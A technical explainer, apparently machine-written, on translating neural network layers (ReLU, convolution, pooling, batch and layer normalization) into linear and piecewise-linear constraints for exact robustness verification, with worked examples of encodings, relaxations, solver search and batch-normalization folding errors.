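# Translating convolutional, pooling, residual and normalization layers into piecewise-linear constraints

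## What does a solver need from each layer of a network?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole region of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The usual example is an image classifier, where the goal is to prove that the network keeps its label for every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most a small number ε. Many accurate classifiers lack this property. Researchers call an image that exposes the failure an adversarial example, and the change to the pixels can be too slight for a person to notice.

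A verifier is exact (or "complete") if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or an input that breaks the property. Incomplete verifiers analyse a looser description that allows more behaviours than the network has, so they run faster but sometimes reach no verdict. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the smallest pixel change that alters the label for small classifiers of handwritten digits. The best incomplete method in their comparison could certify less than half of that distance. Exact verification requires expressing the network in a form the solver can decide. For the methods described here, that form consists of linear equations, linear inequalities and either-or conditions.

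### The exact query

The verifier assigns a variable to each pixel, intermediate value and output score. It adds constraints that keep the pixels inside the chosen region, constraints that tie each layer's values to those of earlier layers, and the negation of the property. The result is an exact query, a set of constraints that has a solution exactly when the network can violate the property. The pixel values in any solution are a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the field's annual competition, in which a specification file describes counterexamples, so a verdict of "unsatisfiable" proves the property.

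Negating a property can by itself produce an either-or condition. For example, the negation of "the true label outscores every other label" is "at least one other label scores as high or higher", and which label that is isn't known in advance. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, avoid this complication by appending layers so that the network outputs a single number that is positive exactly when the property holds. If the property is that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds b, one extra layer that computes the sum and subtracts b is enough. Properties joined by "and" or "or" also need maximum units.

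The layers form the middle part of the query. The verifier runs after training, so the weights are fixed numbers and only the values flowing through the network are unknown. An affine map is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, such as p = 2v − 3w + 1, and it enters the query as a linear equation with no cases to choose between. If every layer were affine, the query for a simple property would be a linear program, which solvers handle routinely. But a stack of affine layers computes only a single affine map, so designers put nonlinear functions between them.

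In most image networks, a solver needs each layer expressed as a piecewise-linear function, which is affine on each of finitely many regions whose borders are given by linear inequalities. Each affine case is called a phase. To describe the function exactly, the verifier writes a disjunction, a condition that at least one of several sets of linear constraints holds. A solver can handle a disjunction with a case split, which replaces one query with several, each with one phase fixed. The original query has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does. Bunel and colleagues note that adding disjunctions turns a problem that ordinary linear programming can solve into an NP-hard one, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

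### ReLU, written two ways

The reference case is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero: y = max(x, 0). Here x is the weighted sum that arrives at the unit and y is what the unit hands on. As a disjunction it reads

(y = 0 and x ≤ 0) or (y = x and x ≥ 0).

The two phases overlap at x = 0, which does no harm, since both give y = 0 there.

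Some solvers accept only linear constraints plus variables restricted to whole numbers. For them Tjeng and colleagues write the same function with a binary variable a, which can be only 0 or 1, and with two constants l and u that satisfy l ≤ x ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which adds no restriction because x − l is never negative. When a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. The first then requires x ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which also adds no restriction. So a = 0 selects the zero phase and a = 1 selects the pass-through phase, and the constants are just large enough to make the other phase's inequality redundant. Constraints that work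 this way are called big-M constraints, after the letter M that textbooks use for the large constant.

The constants must bound every input the unit can receive. Suppose a verifier uses u = 3 for a unit whose input can reach 5. At x = 5, the choice a = 0 fails because y would have to be both 0 and at least 5, and a = 1 fails because y = 5 violates y ≤ 3. The query therefore excludes a real behaviour of the network, and an "unsatisfiable" verdict is not a proof. Bounds that are looser than necessary are safe because they leave the set of whole-number solutions unchanged, though they make the problem harder to solve.

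### Bounds and stable units

The bounds l and u are proven lower and upper limits on a variable over the input region. The fastest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. For p = 2v − 3w + 1 with v and w both between 0 and 1, the smallest value is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and the largest is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. Interval arithmetic treats the inputs of each unit as independent, which holds for pixels in a box but not for values deeper in the network, so the ranges grow looser from layer to layer. A slower method minimizes and maximizes the variable with a linear program that includes the constraints of the earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and the linear program only where a tighter bound could still improve the encoding.

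The encoding of a ReLU depends on the signs of the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on its input x. If u ≤ 0, the output y is always zero, so the verifier writes y = 0. If l ≥ 0, the verifier writes y = x. In both cases the unit is stable, meaning that its bounds allow only one phase, and it needs no binary variable or split. A unit is unstable if its input range includes both negative and positive numbers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) works through a network with four ReLUs in which the third receives z₁ + 3z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are themselves ReLU outputs. That sum cannot be negative, so the third unit is stable and the query needs three binary variables instead of four.

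Savings on real networks can be much larger, because the input region is small and most units never change sign within it. For one convolutional digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found on average about 312 units per image that they could not prove stable, well under one per cent. That network was trained for provable robustness, and training affects the number of unstable units so much that a network's size is a poor guide to the size of its query. Two other classifiers in the same experiments share one architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained for provable robustness had about 121 possibly unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the one trained on adversarial examples had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

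### The triangle relaxation

Solvers avoid many splits by first trying a relaxation, a looser and purely linear description that contains every true behaviour and perhaps some false ones. If even the relaxed query has no solution, neither has the exact one. For an unstable ReLU the standard choice is the triangle relaxation of Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*:

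y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against x, the last inequality keeps y on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities together enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the ReLU itself. With l = −1 and u = 3, the top edge is y = 3(x + 1)/4, so at x = 0 the relaxation allows any y from 0 to 0.75, while the real unit outputs 0.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) also derives the triangle from the big-M constraints. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on y are u·a, which rises with a, and x − l(1 − a), which falls with a. The largest possible y is where these limits meet, at a = (x − l)/(u − l), and substituting this into u·a gives the triangle's top edge. No linear description of a single unit is tighter, but several units considered together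 can have a tighter one because their inputs depend on the same pixels.

### How solvers search

An SMT solver decides logical combinations of constraints, here by using case splits and linear arithmetic. In Ehlers's tool Planet, a logic component represents the phases of every unit with true-or-false variables and fixes phases one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear programming component tests whether the phases fixed so far are consistent, using triangles to approximate the undecided units. If the test fails, no choice of the remaining phases can work. The solver then looks for a small group of phases that already conflict, such as "unit 3 passes and unit 17 is zero", and stores a rule against that combination so that it can skip every later branch containing it. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, describes an SMT solver for linear real arithmetic with ReLU constraints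 that delays case splits. It keeps a current value for every variable, satisfies the linear constraints first, and then repairs violated ReLUs one at a time, splitting a unit only after repairing it too often. The SMT approach remains competitive, with NeuralSAT, which follows this design, placing fourth in the 2026 competition.

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, so it needs the big-M form. It first lets every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1 and solves the resulting linear program. If that program has no solution, the search ends. If it has a solution in which every binary variable is 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, say a = 0.4, and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, each with its own linear program. Good bounds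 can make this search very short. For the 4,804-unit classifier trained for provable robustness, Tjeng and colleagues report a mean of 1.91 subproblems per image and a median of zero. This method lets the verifier use a mature commercial solver, but such a solver is not specialized for networks.

Branch and bound uses a relaxation to bound each subproblem and splits those it cannot settle. With the property in the single-output form described earlier, the task is to find out whether the smallest possible output is positive. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the output, and if that bound is positive, the subproblem is finished. Running the network on any concrete input gives an upper bound on the minimum, and if that bound is negative, the input is a counterexample. If neither test settles a subproblem, the solver splits it, either on a unit's phase or on the input region. MILP solvers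 also search this way, and Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that Reluplex and Planet fit the same scheme, so these families of methods overlap. On 188 properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, Reluplex solved 79 per cent within two hours, while the best new variant in that paper solved 98 per cent within one hour. The variant took about 1.8 seconds on each subproblem, against 0.3 for Reluplex, but its tighter bounds left far fewer subproblems to examine. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search and uses an MILP formulation for smaller networks.

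### One query by hand

A network with two ReLUs, which Bunel and colleagues use as their running example, is small enough to solve on paper. In fresh letters, its inputs v and w lie between −2 and 2, and it computes

p = v + w, q = −v − w, r = max(p, 0), s = max(q, 0), z = −r − s.

The property is z > −5, so the query contains these constraints and the negation, z ≤ −5. Interval arithmetic puts p and q between −4 and 4, which makes both units unstable. It puts r and s between 0 and 4 and therefore z between −8 and 0, which is too loose to prove the property.

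With triangles, the top edges are r ≤ (p + 4)/2 and s ≤ (q + 4)/2. Adding them gives r + s ≤ (p + q + 8)/2. Since q = −p, the right-hand side is 4, so z ≥ −4 and the query has no solution. The proof takes no splits. An MILP solver also finishes at its first linear program, because freeing the binary variables leaves exactly these triangles. (The 2020 paper prints −3 as the refined lower bound, but the input v = w = 2 gives z = −4. The proof goes through with the correct figure.)

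A weaker relaxation makes splitting necessary. Reluplex replaces the top edge of the triangle by the flat limit y ≤ u, here r ≤ 4 and s ≤ 4. The relaxed query now has false solutions, among them v = w = 0 with r = 1, s = 4 and z = −5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which violates z ≤ −5, and arrives at these values by fixing the linear constraints. But s = 4 does not match q = 0. The solver repairs the mismatch by setting q = 4, and restores the linear equations by moving to v = w = −2. Now p = −4 while r is still 1, so the other ReLU fails. Setting r = 0 would break z ≤ −5 again, and repairs of this kind can go round without end. A split on the first unit stops them:

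- If p ≤ 0 and r = 0, then z = −s, which is at least −4. This contradicts z ≤ −5.
- If p ≥ 0 and r = p, then q = −p cannot be positive. The second unit has become stable, with s = 0, so z = −p, which is again at least −4.

Both branches close after one split. The second closes only because the solver recomputed the bounds on q after fixing the phase of the other unit. With the old limit s ≤ 4, the values r = 4 and s = 4 would still satisfy the constraints, and the solver would have to split the second unit as well.

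Tightening the property to z > −3 changes the answer. The query z ≤ −3 is satisfiable under the triangle relaxation, for instance at v = w = 0 with r = s = 2 and z = −4. That solution is false, since the real network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. A solver that splits on p finds v = w = 2 with r = 4, s = 0 and z = −4 in the branch p ≥ 0. The real network computes these values, so they are a counterexample to the property.

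### Affine, piecewise-linear or neither

A layer's translation depends on the kind of function it computes. An affine layer adds only linear equations. Convolution, average pooling, the additions in residual connections, and batch normalization after training are all affine. A piecewise-linear layer adds a disjunction for each unit whose bounds allow more than one phase. ReLU and leaky ReLU units have two phases each, and a max-pooling unit has one for each value in its pooling window.

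Some layers are neither affine nor piecewise linear, so no exact query of this kind exists for them. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which are built from the exponential function, are not affine on any interval, so no finite list of phases reproduces them. There may be no algorithm that can always decide queries with such functions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that whether one exists is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, whether real arithmetic with exponentiation is decidable. The known positive answer assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory, and so does the new derivation in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026). Layers that square a value or multiply two variables also fall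 outside linear constraints, but Tarski showed that real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable. Verifiers can still enclose all these functions in relaxations and often prove properties that way, though the search is not guaranteed to end in a verdict.

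## How do convolution, average pooling and batch normalization become linear equations?

A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant, with separate weights for each output. A convolution, the basic layer of most image networks, also computes weighted sums, but each output depends on only a few neighbouring inputs, and all outputs use the same weights. A convolution is still an affine map, so the verifier writes one linear equation for each output.

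### Convolution as a matrix

The shared weights form the kernel, a short list that slides along the input. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the formula for one dimension. If the input x has l values and the kernel w has k weights, output number i is

vᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖxᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ + b,

where b is a constant that all outputs share. The kernel fits in l − k + 1 places, which is therefore the number of outputs. With the input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), the kernel (1, −1) and b = 0, the layer has three:

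v₁ = x₁ − x₂, v₂ = x₂ − x₃, v₃ = x₃ − x₄.

On a row of pixels, this kernel gives zero where two neighbours are equally bright and a value far from zero where the brightness jumps. The same layer as a matrix looks like this:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| v₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right. On a real image the matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero, because a kernel covers a small patch of a large picture. (Mathematicians reverse the kernel before sliding it, and neural network libraries do not. A translator that followed the mathematical definition would flip the sign of every output in this example.)

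The equations constrain the three outputs more tightly than a separate range for each would. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts each output between −1 and 1, and so their sum between −3 and 3. Adding the three equations gives v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = x₁ − x₄, which lies between −1 and 1. A linear programming solver can derive this tighter bound because the query contains the equations.

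### Stride, padding and channels

The stride is the number of places the kernel moves between one output and the next. With stride 2, only the first and third rows of the matrix in the example remain, and the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄.

Zero padding surrounds the input with zeros so that the kernel can extend past the input's border. One zero at each end of the example adds two outputs, 0 − x₁ = −x₁ at the left and x₄ − 0 = x₄ at the right. The padded zeros are constants, so they need no variables, and the translator omits their terms. Rows for border positions therefore have fewer nonzero entries than rows for the interior. With p zeros at each end and stride s, the number of outputs is (l + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down.

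A colour image has three channels, which hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Deeper in a network there may be dozens or hundreds of channels. A kernel covers a small patch in height and width but all the input channels, and each output channel has its own kernel and constant. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, write out the MILP equation for every output position. With no padding and a stride of 1, a p by q kernel applied to an input of height h, width g and c channels produces (h − p + 1)(g − q + 1) equations with pqc terms each. Their encoding uses binary variables for the ReLU and max-pooling steps that follow, but not for the convolution.

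### What unrolling costs

Unrolling a convolution means writing it out position by position in this way. In the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the first layer applies 16 kernels of 4 by 4 to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with stride 2, and has 14 × 14 × 16 = 3,136 outputs. The second applies 32 kernels of 4 by 4 across those 16 channels and has 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 outputs. Together the two layers have fewer than 8,500 trained parameters, but unrolled they become 4,704 equations with up to 450,000 terms. Sparsity still keeps the equations much smaller than those of a fully connected network, where a second layer of the same size would alone need 4.9 million terms.

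Ostrovsky and colleagues say this is the usual practice and can significantly increase the number of constraints. Their tool, CNN-ABS, cuts the connections into some units and lets each of those units take any value within its proven bounds. Earlier units that no longer influence the output then drop out of the query. The smaller query is a relaxation of the original, so if it has a solution that the real network does not reproduce, the tool restores some connections and tries again. Using the SMT-based verifier Marabou as its solver, CNN-ABS cut running time by 15.7 per cent on average and by 24.6 per cent in the median. Dropping a unit also removes its ReLU and any case split it might have needed, so these savings don't measure how much time the convolution equations alone add.

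Other verifiers never write the matrix out. nnenum passes whole sets of images through a convolution directly, as its developers describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN carry linear lower and upper bounds from layer to layer. For a linear layer, both bounds are the layer itself, so this step loses no precision, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies the same rule to networks that encode data for noisy communication channels. However a verifier stores the convolution, the layer adds no disjunction, though its weights affect how many of the ReLUs after it are unstable.

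### Average pooling

A pooling layer shrinks its input by replacing each pooling window, a small group of neighbouring values, with one number. Average pooling uses the mean. With windows of two, the input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) becomes

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2, z₂ = (x₃ + x₄)/2.

Average pooling over non-overlapping pairs of values is a convolution with kernel (½, ½) and stride 2. The window size determines the weights, so they need no training, and the layer treats each channel separately. Many image classifiers end with global average pooling, which takes the mean of a whole channel. For a channel of 7 by 7 values, this mean is one linear equation with 49 input terms.

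When average pooling uses padding, some implementations divide the sum at the border by the full window size, and others divide it by the number of unpadded values in the window. Both are affine, but they give different equations. With windows of two and a padded zero before x₁, the first output is x₁/2 under the first convention and x₁ under the second, so the translator has to follow the setting in the network file.

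Folding merges consecutive affine maps into one by recomputing the weights and constants. Suppose average pooling follows the convolution in the running example, and the first pooling window holds v₁ = x₁ − x₂ and v₂ = x₂ − x₃. Their mean is (x₁ − x₃)/2, because x₂ cancels. Folding the two layers removes v₁ and v₂ from the query and tightens the bounds from interval arithmetic. With pixels between 0 and 1, the separate layers give a range of −1 to 1 for the mean, while the folded equation gives the exact range, −0.5 to 0.5.

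The merge also works in reverse. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* documents a tool that prepares networks in ONNX, a common file format, for the company's chips. One step splits a large global average into smaller averages followed by a global one. The split is exact only if all the windows have the same size. For example, averaging x₁, x₂ and x₃ first and then averaging the result with x₄ would give x₄ a weight of one half instead of one quarter.

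### Batch normalization after training

Batch normalization shifts and rescales the values in each channel to keep them in a similar range throughout training. For an incoming value v it computes

y = γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. The layer also keeps running averages of both. These averages are fixed when training ends, and the deployed network uses them for every image. The scale γ and the shift β are trained weights, also fixed by then. Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the pixel limit ε of a robustness property.

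With everything except v fixed, the formula is an affine map with slope s = γ/√(σ² + ε):

y = sv + (β − sμ).

For γ = 4, β = 3, μ = 0.5 and σ² + ε = 4, the slope is 4/√4 = 2 and the constant is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, so batch normalization becomes y = 2v + 2.

A translator can put this equation directly into the query. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) multiply both sides by the standard deviation to remove the division. With the numbers above, that gives 2y = 4v + 4. Their networks use only the weights +1 and −1, and writing the normalization as a separate equation leaves those weights unchanged.

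### Folding into the layer before

In many convolutional networks, batch normalization comes directly after a convolution and before the ReLU. Two affine maps then stand next to each other, and the translator can fold the second into the first. If the convolution computes v = w·x + b, where w·x stands for the weighted sum, then

y = s(w·x + b − μ) + β = (sw)·x + s(b − μ) + β.

The new kernel is the old one times s, and the new constant is s(b − μ) + β. In the running example, the kernel (1, −1) becomes (2, −2) and the constant becomes 2(0 − 0.5) + 3 = 2:

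y₁ = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, y₂ = 2x₂ − 2x₃ + 2, y₃ = 2x₃ − 2x₄ + 2.

As a check, the original convolution maps the input (1, 0, 1, 1) to 1, −1 and 0, which the normalization turns into 4, 0 and 2. The folded equations also give 4, 0 and 2. In a layer with many output channels, each channel has its own s, μ and β, so the translator rescales each kernel separately.

Folding removes one variable and one equation for every position in every channel. If the 4,804-unit classifier had batch normalization after both convolutions, folding would remove 4,704 of each. It would not remove any case splits, nor would it tighten the bounds from interval arithmetic, because batch normalization acts on one value at a time and interval arithmetic loses no precision on such a step. The folded network computes the same function in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make its outputs differ slightly.

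Normalization can be folded into a convolution only if the convolution's output goes nowhere else. Any other branch that reads this output needs the values from before normalization, and after folding it would receive the wrong ones. *SlimONNX*, Zhongkui Ma's account of building a tool that simplifies network files for verifiers, includes this check. It also warns that the fold is wrong for a network exported in training mode, because the statistics still change with the batch.

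Batch normalization can still be folded into a convolution when some types of layer sit between them. For example, AMD's tool can fold past a concatenation, which stacks the channels of several convolutions, by splitting the normalization's parameters into groups that match those convolutions. If there is no suitable layer to fold into, the tool can rewrite batch normalization as a separate convolution with a 1 by 1 kernel for each channel.

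### Normalization after a ReLU

Some networks normalize after the ReLU, so the normalization cannot be folded backward into the layer before the ReLU. For example, if y = 2·max(v, 0) + 2 and v = −3, the correct output is 2, but moving the normalization in front of the ReLU would give max(2·(−3) + 2, 0) = 0. A positive scale alone could be moved, since max(2v, 0) = 2·max(v, 0), but the shift cannot.

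The normalization can still fold forward into the next affine layer. Write it as y = sx + t, where x is now the ReLU's output and t = β − sμ. If the next layer computes w·y + b, substituting gives

(sw)·x + b + t(w₁ + … + wₖ).

The weights are again multiplied by s, but the constant now depends on the sum of the kernel's weights. For the kernel (1, −1) and y = 2x + 2, the new kernel is (2, −2) and the new constant is 2(1 − 1) = 0. Folding backward gave the same kernel with the constant 2, so a translator that mixes up the order of the two layers gets every output wrong by 2. With several channels, each input channel of the next layer has its own s and t, and the translator multiplies each kernel's weights for that channel by its s.

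### The padding error

The forward formula is correct only if every kernel weight multiplies a normalized value. Zero padding violates this condition because the network pads after normalizing, so the padded zeros never receive the shift t.

Take a normalization that computes y = x + 1, followed by a convolution with kernel (1, 1, 1), b = 0 and one padded zero at each end. In the interior, the output is

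(x₁ + 1) + (x₂ + 1) + (x₃ + 1) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 3.

At the left edge, it is

0 + (x₁ + 1) + (x₂ + 1) = x₁ + x₂ + 2.

An ordinary convolution has a single constant for each output channel, and the forward formula sets it to 3 everywhere. The correct constant is 3 inside but 2 at the edge, so the folded network is wrong by 1 at both ends.

This error can produce a false proof. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the property to verify is that the left output is always at least 2.5. The real network violates it at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the left output is 2. In the incorrectly folded query, that output is never below 3, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

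In two dimensions, the error affects the positions where the kernel overlaps the padding. For a 3 by 3 kernel with one ring of zero padding, these are 52 of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 channel and 24 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 channel. If all nine weights are 1 and the shift is 1, the correct constant is 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners.

There are two ways to fold correctly:

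- Use a separate constant for each position. An unrolled convolution already has one equation per position, so different constants cost nothing extra. In a network file, the translator can write a convolution without a constant, followed by the addition of a fixed array.
- Pad with the value that the normalization sends to zero. For y = x + 1 that value is −1, and the left edge becomes −1 + x₁ + x₂ + 3 = x₁ + x₂ + 2, as it should. In general the value is μ − β√(σ² + ε)/γ, and each channel has its own. If γ is 0, the normalization outputs the constant β whatever its input, and unless β is also 0, no padding value works.

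Tool builders tend to avoid the fold instead. The *SlimONNX* code computes one shared constant, which is wrong when there is padding, and the documentation warns against using the fold if the convolution has padding and the normalization has a nonzero shift. The preset for one competition benchmark, a set of image-generating networks, switches the fold off for this reason. The normalization then stays in the file as a separate layer, which adds some equations but is correct. Padding is harmless when the convolution comes first, because the normalization then acts on the convolution's finished output, although one passage in the article says the problem arises in that order. AMD's documentation lists only folds into earlier layers.

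### Normalization computed from the current input

Layer, group and instance normalization use nearly the same formula as batch normalization, but they compute μ and σ² from each input, even after training. Instance normalization computes them over all positions in one channel of one image, and group normalization computes them over a group of channels. Layer normalization computes them over all the features of one input or, in a transformer, over the features of one token (a piece of text or a patch of an image).

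μ and σ² are then variables in the query. Subtracting the mean is still affine, because a mean is a weighted sum, but dividing by the standard deviation is not, because the numerator and denominator both depend on the pixels.

Two features are enough to see that no list of phases can describe the result. Let their values be t and −t. The mean is 0 and the variance is t², so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the first output is

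t/√(t² + ε).

With ε = 1, the outputs at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are about 0, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95. The slope falls steadily, from 1 at t = 0 to 0.35 at t = 1 and 0.09 at t = 2, so the curve, like the sigmoid, is not affine on any interval. Adding more features with the value 0 changes these numbers, but the curve is still not affine on any interval.

An exact description exists if the query may multiply variables. The translator can introduce a positive variable r for the divisor, with r² equal to the variance plus ε, and require that r times each normalized value equals the feature minus the mean. Tarski's result on real arithmetic shows that these polynomial constraints are decidable, but general methods for deciding them are far too slow for a network of useful size.

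The translator also cannot fold these layers into adjacent ones. Ma reports that users asked for group normalization to be folded like batch normalization, but fixed weights cannot replace a divisor that changes with the input. Only the last step, scaling by γ and shifting by β, can be folded into the next affine layer.

Large language models have mostly moved from layer normalization to RMSNorm, a simpler variant that does not subtract the mean and divides by the square root of the average square. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a transformer-based image classifier that makes the same change, and reports an accuracy gain of 0.2 percentage points for one model size. The change makes no difference to exact verification, because RMSNorm produces the same curve as layer normalization for the features t and −t.

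### How verifiers handle these layers

Verifiers that accept layer normalization use relaxations. Shi and colleagues break a network down into elementary operations such as multiplication, division, squares and square roots, and enclose each one between linear bounds. For a product xy with both factors between 0 and 1, the bounds are

xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y.

At x = y = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.5. GenBaB, a verifier that is part of α,β-CROWN, can narrow this gap by splitting the range of a factor. If x lies between 0 and 0.5 in one branch and between 0.5 and 1 in the other, the widest gap in each branch is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each further split shrinks the gap for a product without ever closing it, whereas one split is enough to close the gap for a ReLU.

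Shi and colleagues tested it on small vision transformers, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1/255 and limiting verification to 300 seconds per image. They excluded images that a simple relaxation could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The table gives the number of images verified.

| Layers | Attention heads | Images tested | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all nonlinear operations |
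|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting made a large difference, but nearly all of the gain came from the ReLUs. Splitting the ranges of products, quotients and roots as well added one or two images per model.

Layer normalization also limits the size of the normalized values, whatever the input. Before the final scaling and shift, the d normalized values have mean 0, and their squares add up to at most d. If one of them is a, the others add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(d − 1). Hence a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which simplifies to a² ≤ d − 1. No normalized value can therefore exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 11.3 for d = 128. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to stop ranges from growing with depth in transformers. The limit is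 the same for a tiny input region as for a huge one, so on its own it is of little use for analyzing small changes to an image.

Another approach is to change the network before training it. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) found that standard layer normalization loosened the certified bounds on text classifiers, and removed the division by the standard deviation. The remaining expression, w(x − μ) + b, is affine. With four features, the first output is w(3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/4 + b. The certified bounds became significantly tighter, and accuracy was slightly lower on one dataset and slightly higher on the other. These results come from small models, and any proof applies only to the modified network.

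Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization would also make the layer affine, and some designers of vision transformers do this for speed. EfficientViT is one example, according to *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025). However, *Leveraging Batch Normalization for Vision Transformers* reports frequent crashes in early attempts. *IBNorm* (2025) states that layer normalization performs much better than batch normalization on vision transformers, though it gives no accuracy for the batch-normalized versions. It found that batch normalization performed better on a convolutional network.

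The verification competition's vision transformers appear to use batch normalization as well. The *SlimONNX* preset for that 2023 benchmark enables folding batch normalization into the fully connected layers before and after it, which would serve no purpose in a network without batch normalization.

Even so, these networks are not piecewise linear, because their attention layers, which mix information between image patches, multiply variables by each other and use softmax, a function built from exponentials. This led to wrong answers from Marabou in 2023. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), the competition version of Marabou first computed bounds on these networks and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Gurobi sometimes reported that the constraints had no solution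 when a counterexample was expected.

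## How is max-pooling written exactly?

Max-pooling replaces each pooling window with its largest value, so the output is the strongest response to a feature anywhere in the window. Unlike average pooling, it is not affine. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 2, so an affine map that matched these outputs would also give 2 at their midpoint (1, 1), but the maximum there is 1.

Max-pooling is piecewise linear, with one phase for each value in the window. If the window holds x₁, …, xₖ, then y = xᵢ wherever xᵢ is at least as large as all the others. In the query this becomes k inequalities and a disjunction:

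y ≥ x₁, …, y ≥ xₖ, and (y = x₁ or … or y = xₖ).

The inequalities and the disjunction are both needed. For the inputs 2, 1 and 0, the inequalities alone would allow y = 5, and the disjunction alone would allow y = 0. Together they allow only y = 2.

When inputs tie for the largest value, several phases apply, but all give the same y. Ties are common because pooling often follows a ReLU, and a window can then contain several zeros. The translator must therefore allow the phases to overlap. If it required the selected input to be strictly larger than the rest, a window of four zeros would have no valid phase, and the query would exclude a real behaviour of the network.

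### Splitting on the largest input

Ehlers built support for max-pooling into Planet so that users would not have to imitate it with a much larger number of ReLUs. For each input of a pooling unit, Planet's logic component has a Boolean variable that is true if that input supplies the output. One rule requires at least one of these variables to be true, and a rule for each pair forbids both from being true, so a window of four values needs seven rules. When the solver selects input i, it adds the equation y = xᵢ to the linear program, which already contains y ≥ xⱼ for every j. If several inputs tie for the maximum, it may select any of them.

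Bounds can determine which input a pooling unit selects without a split. In an example from the same paper, a pooling unit reads two ReLU outputs, one between 0 and 1.5 and the other between 0.1 and 2. If the solver puts the first ReLU in its zero phase, that output is 0 and the other is at least 0.1, so the pooling unit must select the second. Planet makes such deductions from the bounds, without solving a linear program.

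Adding an equation at each split is expensive for some solvers. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, works on a table of equations called a tableau, and a new equation means recomputing the tableau from scratch. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a way around this. Before the search starts, Marabou introduces a variable for each difference between the output and an input:

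dᵢ = y − xᵢ, dᵢ ≥ 0.

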